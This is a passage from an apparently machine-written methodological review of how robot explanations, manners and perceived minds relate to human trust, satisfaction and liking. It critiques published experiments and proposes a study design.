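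In stronger designs, researchers manipulate the mediator itself. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* describes a blockage design, in which researchers prevent the supposed mediator from changing and check whether the effect disappears. For iCub, they could randomly vary both the quality of the explanations and whether viewers learn in advance how often the robot identifies the right person. Viewers who know the robot's accuracy have less reason to infer its competence from the explanations.

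Suppose that better explanations raise trust by 0.8 points among viewers who don't know how accurate the robot is, but by only 0.3 points among those who do. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) calls the 0.5-point difference the eliminated effect, and shows that researchers can estimate it under weaker assumptions than an indirect effect requires. The eliminated effect is not the same as the indirect effect, because explanations might matter less to people who already know that a robot is accurate, even if explanations don't normally raise trust by making it seem competent.

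Liking and perceived experience are harder to change in isolation. A cuter voice might make iCub more likeable, but it could also make it seem warmer, less competent or easier to understand. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* proposes a more indirect approach, in which researchers add or remove features of the treatment that should affect some mediators and not others. The iCub team could remove the happy mouth but keep the coloured lights that show the robot's role in the conversation. If liking fell but viewers still knew what the lights meant, the mouth's contribution to liking would not depend on that information.

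*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes designing experiments that can isolate a mediator as still a research problem. Until someone runs such an experiment on a robot's explanations, a paper like the iCub study can report that the association between usefulness and trust is statistically consistent with a path through perceived competence. It should also state which common causes it measured and that the effects could run in the opposite direction.

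## Comparing with experiments and larger samples

The experiments below changed the explanation, the robot's manner or people's beliefs about its mind. None changed satisfaction with the explanation alone, so they test the links between the four judgments only indirectly. The results suggest that giving a good reason can raise trust in a robot, especially after something has gone wrong, but there is little sign that explaining makes a robot more likeable. Attributing feelings to a machine seems more closely linked to being comfortable around it than to taking its advice.

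### What random assignment adds

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 200 hospital visitors to meet a delivery robot that explains why it has stopped, and the other half to meet one that stops without explaining. The first group is more satisfied and trusts the robot more. Enthusiasm for robots is unlikely to account for this, because random assignment spreads enthusiasts across both groups. Unless the differences are due to chance, the explanation must have changed both ratings.

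This doesn't show that satisfaction changed trust, because visitors also learned from the explanation that the robot had noticed the trolley in its way. That is a good reason to trust the robot, even for someone who found the wording clumsy.

An experiment is more informative about how satisfaction and trust are related when only one of the two ratings changes. If a new explanation raises trust but leaves satisfaction unchanged, satisfaction probably didn't cause the increase.

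### Explanations and likeability

In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people online videos of two simulated humanoid robots playing a complicated version of noughts and crosses. In one group the red robot gave reasons for its moves, in another the blue robot did, and in a control group both only announced their moves. People bet on the winner after each of three clips, and at the end they rated both robots on the Godspeed scales.

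The robots that gave explanations seemed more human-like (an average of 12.42 against 10.97, p = .043) and more lively. They did not seem significantly more likeable, intelligent, competent or safe. With only about 30 people in each group, a comparison between them would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so a modest effect on liking remains possible.

Something other than the explanations clearly affected liking. When only its opponent gave explanations, the red robot scored 17.54 for likeability and the blue robot scored 14.64 (p = .004). In the control group, where neither robot gave explanations, participants placed 57 of the 93 bets on the red robot, although both robots used the same software. The team had given the robots different colours and voices because people in a pilot study couldn't tell them apart. The red robot had a slightly higher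 voice and always sat on the left, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

The fairest test is therefore to compare the version of each robot that gave explanations with the two versions that did not. The table gives the p-values for these comparisons.

| Explaining robot compared with | Liveliness | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Blue robot in the control group | .027 | .799 |
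| Blue robot whose opponent explained | .027 | .276 |
| Red robot in the control group | .191 | .324 |
| Red robot whose opponent explained | .415 | .777 |

Explaining made the blue robot seem significantly livelier, but the evidence for the red robot is weak. There is no evidence that explaining made either robot more likeable. The blue robot that explained wasn't significantly more likeable than the silent blue robots, so Ambsdorf and colleagues read too much into a nonsignificant result when they suggest that explaining cancelled out the blue robot's disadvantage. Their reason is that the blue robot that explained was no longer significantly less likeable than the red ones.

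The explaining robots also talked more, which the team acknowledges could account for their liveliness. A third version that talked as much without giving reasons would have settled this.

An older study shows how satisfaction ratings can partly reflect liking. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) had 53 people watch three robots fetch food in a computer game. The robots acted identically, but one gave human-sounding reasons, one only announced its moves and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the one that gave reasons. Many said it explained what it was doing, but others praised its personality or playfulness, and one said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". The system had learned to imitate what human players say, so its reasons were not necessarily the ones behind its moves. If people count charm as part of a satisfying explanation, satisfaction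 and likeability will correlate without either causing the other.

### When satisfaction and trust come apart

The guide-robot study found that satisfaction and trust were almost interchangeable, but an experiment on self-driving cars found the opposite. In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 270 people to one of three scenes: following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard. Everyone watched three versions of their scene. In one the car only announced what it was doing, in another it added a neutral reason, and in the third it added some soothing words to that reason.

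| Rating | Effect of the wording | Effect of the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | None found (p = .761) | Yes (p < .001) |
| Trust | Yes (p < .001) | None found (p = .700) |
| Perceived risk | Yes (p < .001) | None found (p = .907) |
| Positive emotion | Yes (p < .001) | None found (p = .156) |
| Intention to use | None found (p = .279) | None found (p = .499) |

Both kinds of reason raised trust, but people were no more satisfied with them than with an announcement that gave no reason. People were more satisfied with explanations of hard braking than of following another car, by 0.31 points on a five-point scale, but trusted the car equally in both scenes.

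The analysis seems to have treated the 810 sets of ratings as if they came from 810 people. Even with the strictest correction for this, the effect of the scene on satisfaction remains significant (p = .02). Everyone saw all three wordings, so the same error makes the test of wording too cautious, but the differences between wordings would become significant only if a person's three satisfaction ratings correlated at about .9. The pattern therefore looks fairly reliable, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations raise trust by being satisfying.

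The soothing words themselves added less than the paper's summary suggests. They raised positive emotion by 0.18 points more than the neutral reason did (p = .032), but their slightly larger reduction in perceived risk was not significant (p = .387). Designers who want to put people at ease have some reason to try them, though an anxious passenger may not want a car to sound sympathetic while it brakes.

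*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) found a similar split with a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. (BDI software represents its reasons as beliefs, desires and intentions.) A full explanation lists everything that led to an action. A contrastive explanation is much shorter and answers a narrower question, such as why the robot used its own staff card and not a colleague's. Participants read descriptions of six situations and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none.

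Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But the two groups rated the quality of their explanations similarly on a scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Neither type of explanation significantly raised trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none.

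These results come from 104 people, after Winikoff excluded 27 others because their answers to two measures of trust disagreed. This criterion is risky in an experiment about trust, because if long explanations left people unsure what to think, it would have removed more unsure people from the group given long explanations than from the others.

### Failures and refusals

Reasons may matter more when a robot has disappointed someone. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) gave 162 people stories in which a household robot couldn't do as it was told. In one, a user asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it to keep the counter clear. Each person read four versions of one story. In the first, the robot did nothing and said nothing. In the other three, it did the next best thing, such as putting the groceries on the table, and explained itself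 in increasing detail.

| What the robot explained | Responses calling its action appropriate | Responses calling the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it took no action | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| The type of problem | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| The reason for the problem | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| The reason for the problem and for its solution | 76.5% | 93.2% |

In the first row, the robot neither acted nor explained, so that row differs from the others in two ways. The other three are more useful because the robot did exactly the same thing in each. People found its action more appropriate when they knew the reason. Trust and satisfaction were also higher with either of the more detailed explanations than with the vague one. However, satisfaction here means satisfaction with the robot, and people who read all four versions of a story could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find.

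Explaining a bad decision did not make it acceptable. When a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door for them, people called this inappropriate in 65% of responses. In a follow-up with 24 people and a real robot, most of those who discussed safety risks wanted the robot to stop rather than improvise and explain afterwards.

*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the timing of a question can matter. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point refused to help. It told half of them only that it was busy, and the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

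| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Helping someone else | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason made almost no difference when players were asked after the refusal, but by the end of the game the gap was 1.68 points (p = .026). Asking only after the refusal would have missed this. Players may have needed time to get over their annoyance, or to see the robot come back and work normally.

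A longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, provides weaker evidence for the explanation. Scores fell by 6.35 points out of 100 in the first group (p = .047) and by 5.79 in the second (p = .090). The two drops are almost the same size, but Webb and colleagues take the result as further support for the explanation because only the first was significant. The questionnaire covers many aspects of a robot's performance, so explaining one refusal may have had little effect on most answers.

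The two messages differ in more than how much they explain, because "I'm busy" is curt and saving a life is an unusually good excuse. A more ordinary reason, such as a low battery, might have done less to restore trust.

### The average across 90 studies

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of AI systems in general and found an average correlation of about .20 between explainability and trust (95% interval .17 to .22). If half of a sample received explanations and half didn't, a correlation of this size would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the firefighting game had 19.

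The narrow interval applies only to the average correlation of .20. The studies' results varied much more than chance would produce, with 78% of the variation reflecting real differences. Based on the published figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between about .01 and .37, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen with a particular robot.

The average is also hard to interpret. The figures imply samples of roughly 400 people per study, which is more typical of questionnaire surveys than of laboratory experiments, and Atf and Lewis give no separate averages for the two. In a survey, people who find a system explainable may trust it more simply because they have a good opinion of it. Atf and Lewis nevertheless conclude that explainability bolsters trust. They also say they excluded qualitative studies, but describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring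 trust through interviews and observation.

They excluded emotional trust, so the best available average covers only cognitive trust, not whether explanations make people feel more comfortable with a robot.

### Perceived mind and trust

Perceived experience and trust can rise together because something else raises both. In *Designing Empathetic Companions*, Nardelli, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) had 28 people each hold three five-minute conversations with Navel, the social robot that Ning used. Navel has an expressive face, and its personality changed for each conversation. When agreeable, it was friendly, polite and cooperative, and when disagreeable, it was provocative, selfish and rude.

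People rated the agreeable Navel as more able to feel (3.47 against 2.71 out of 5) and enjoyed talking to it more (3.94 against 2.98). They also found it more capable, ethical, sincere and reliable. Making it more outgoing changed none of these trust ratings, and making it more conscientious changed only how capable people found it.

Changing only the robot's manners affected perceived experience, enjoyment and trust. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, that change alone would produce a correlation of about .26 between perceived experience and enjoyment across these conversations, even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily conclude that people enjoy a robot's company because they think it can feel.

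The disagreeable Navel showed more anger and disgust than the agreeable one, but people still credited it with less feeling. They may have been rating how pleasant it was. A neutral version would have helped show whether people rated the friendly robot higher or only rated the rude one lower.

In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to change beliefs about robot minds directly. In one experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't, and then wrote down why the argument was probably true. Everyone then saw the same picture of a humanlike robot called Erica.

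| Rating (0 to 10) | Told robots can't have minds | Told robots can |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |

This is the most direct evidence that believing in a robot's mind can make people more comfortable with it, although comfort is only one part of affective trust. Perceived danger hardly changed. The videos may also have made people more or less enthusiastic about robots in general, and some people may have felt obliged to sound welcoming because they had just written in favour of robot minds.

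Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows how including human targets can inflate a correlation. Across 301 people who judged a human, an imaginary perfect robot or an existing one, perceived consciousness and soul correlated with comfort at .63. Among those who judged either robot, the correlation was .18. The higher correlation arose mostly because people think humans are conscious and are comfortable being served by them.

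In a study of language models, by contrast, a video that led people to see more of a mind in the systems did not make them trust the systems' answers more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting these systems as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. People who saw the companion video rated the systems' emotional capacities at 2.15 out of 7, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. But they trusted the systems' answers less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). Trust in the group without a video fell in between, so the tool video may have raised trust without the companion video lowering it much.

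Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured whether people followed advice. They asked 410 people which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and let them change their own. The answers came from earlier participants and were right only 62% of the time. When the advice differed from their answer, people switched in 58% of cases.

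People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were slightly less likely to take its advice (−.10), but said they trusted it slightly more on the task (.11) and distinctly more in general (.25). Ratings of its intelligence were strongly related to taking its advice, while ratings of its capacity for emotion were weakly related to ignoring it. This seems reasonable, because being able to feel guilt or hope doesn't help with questions such as how the populations of Colombia and Germany compare.

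The researchers did not randomly assign beliefs about ChatGPT, so these correlations cannot establish causation. But they show that stated trust and reliance can be related to perceived mind in opposite directions in the same people. A robot study that measured only stated trust would not detect this.

The topic probably matters too. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in more than 2,000 conversations with language models, perceived warmth, empathy and competence all predicted trust. Warmth and empathy also predicted how human-like the system seemed. These associations were stronger in conversations about personal topics, such as relationships. Someone asking about a breakup may care whether the adviser seems to understand feelings, even if someone asking about Colombia doesn't.

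### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because "trust" can mean feeling comfortable shopping beside a robot, believing that it is sincere or accepting its answer to a factual question. Believing that a robot can feel may make people more comfortable around it without making them more likely to accept its answers. Results on ChatGPT's factual advice are therefore weak evidence of whether a patient will relax when a care robot takes her arm.

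How effective reasons seem also depends on the comparison group. A robot that gives reasons does much better than one that is curt or does nothing, but its advantage is smaller over one that works properly without comment. Perhaps people want reasons mainly when they are already wondering what went wrong. This would explain why reasons helped after the refusal in the firefighting game, while long accounts of how to make pancakes did not. However, Jin and colleagues found that reasons raised trust about equally whether the car was braking hard or just following traffic, so this can't be the whole explanation.

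Most of these experiments used videos, pictures or written stories. Ambsdorf and colleagues cite research finding that video studies generally give results similar to live ones, but that people can feel more empathy for a robot that is physically present and be more willing to cooperate with it. Videos are therefore probably good enough for choosing between two wordings. They are less suitable for measuring perceived experience or affective trust, because the robot's presence seems likely to change those judgments.

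Participants in Nardelli and colleagues' study met the robot Navel in person, and even the rude version scored 2.71 out of 5 for its capacity to feel. AI systems usually get near-zero ratings from people who have only seen a picture and a caption. Navel's face and the different questionnaire could also explain the higher score, so a study would need to show the same robot live and on video to measure the effect of presence.

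Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. In the firefighting game, the benefit of an explanation grew over a few minutes. Over repeated meetings it might keep growing, or it might disappear once people have seen how reliable the robot is. For example, hospital staff who have worked with a delivery robot for a month may pay little attention to its explanations.

### An experiment that would separate satisfaction from liking

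The simplest design would vary the explanation and the robot's charm independently. For example, a robot that guides visitors through an office building might have to change its route. It could tell half of them that the lift ahead is broken, so it will use the other lift. It could give the rest a placebo explanation, saying that its route has changed, so it will use the other lift.

Before setting off, the robot also spends a minute either chatting warmly with the visitor or reciting neutral facts about the building. A separate coin toss decides which. The robot's voice, colour and position stay the same throughout, and so does the wording of each explanation. The results should then distinguish between four possibilities:

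| What is really going on | A real reason raises | Friendly chat raises |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying explanations make a robot likeable | Satisfaction and liking | Liking only |
| Liking makes explanations seem better | Satisfaction only | Liking and satisfaction |
| Both happen, or people form one overall impression | Both | Both |
| The two judgments are separate | Satisfaction only | Liking only |

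Most visitors should be randomly split into two equal groups, one rating only the explanation and the other only the robot. If the real reason raises liking among people who never rated the explanation, they can't have been trying to make two sets of answers agree. A smaller third group could complete both questionnaires to show how large a correlation an ordinary study would have found.

The first row of the table would still be ambiguous. A real reason is more satisfying, but it also shows that the robot knows about the broken lift, and people may like a competent robot. Another version could have a receptionist give the same reason while the robot stays silent. If visitors like the robot just as much, simply knowing why the route changed probably helps. If they like it more only when it gives the reason itself, they may be giving it credit for being considerate or well informed.

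Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations requires about 200 people who rate how much they like the robot and another 200 who rate their satisfaction with its explanations. Any effect of explanations on liking that works through satisfaction is likely to be weaker. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires nearly 800 people per questionnaire, which is realistic for an online video study but not for one with a real robot in a corridor. The best plan is probably to run the full design online and then repeat the most interesting comparison with a few hundred people and a real robot. Some of those people should return a week later for a second walk, on which the robot takes a wrong turn and they choose whether to follow it or find their own way.
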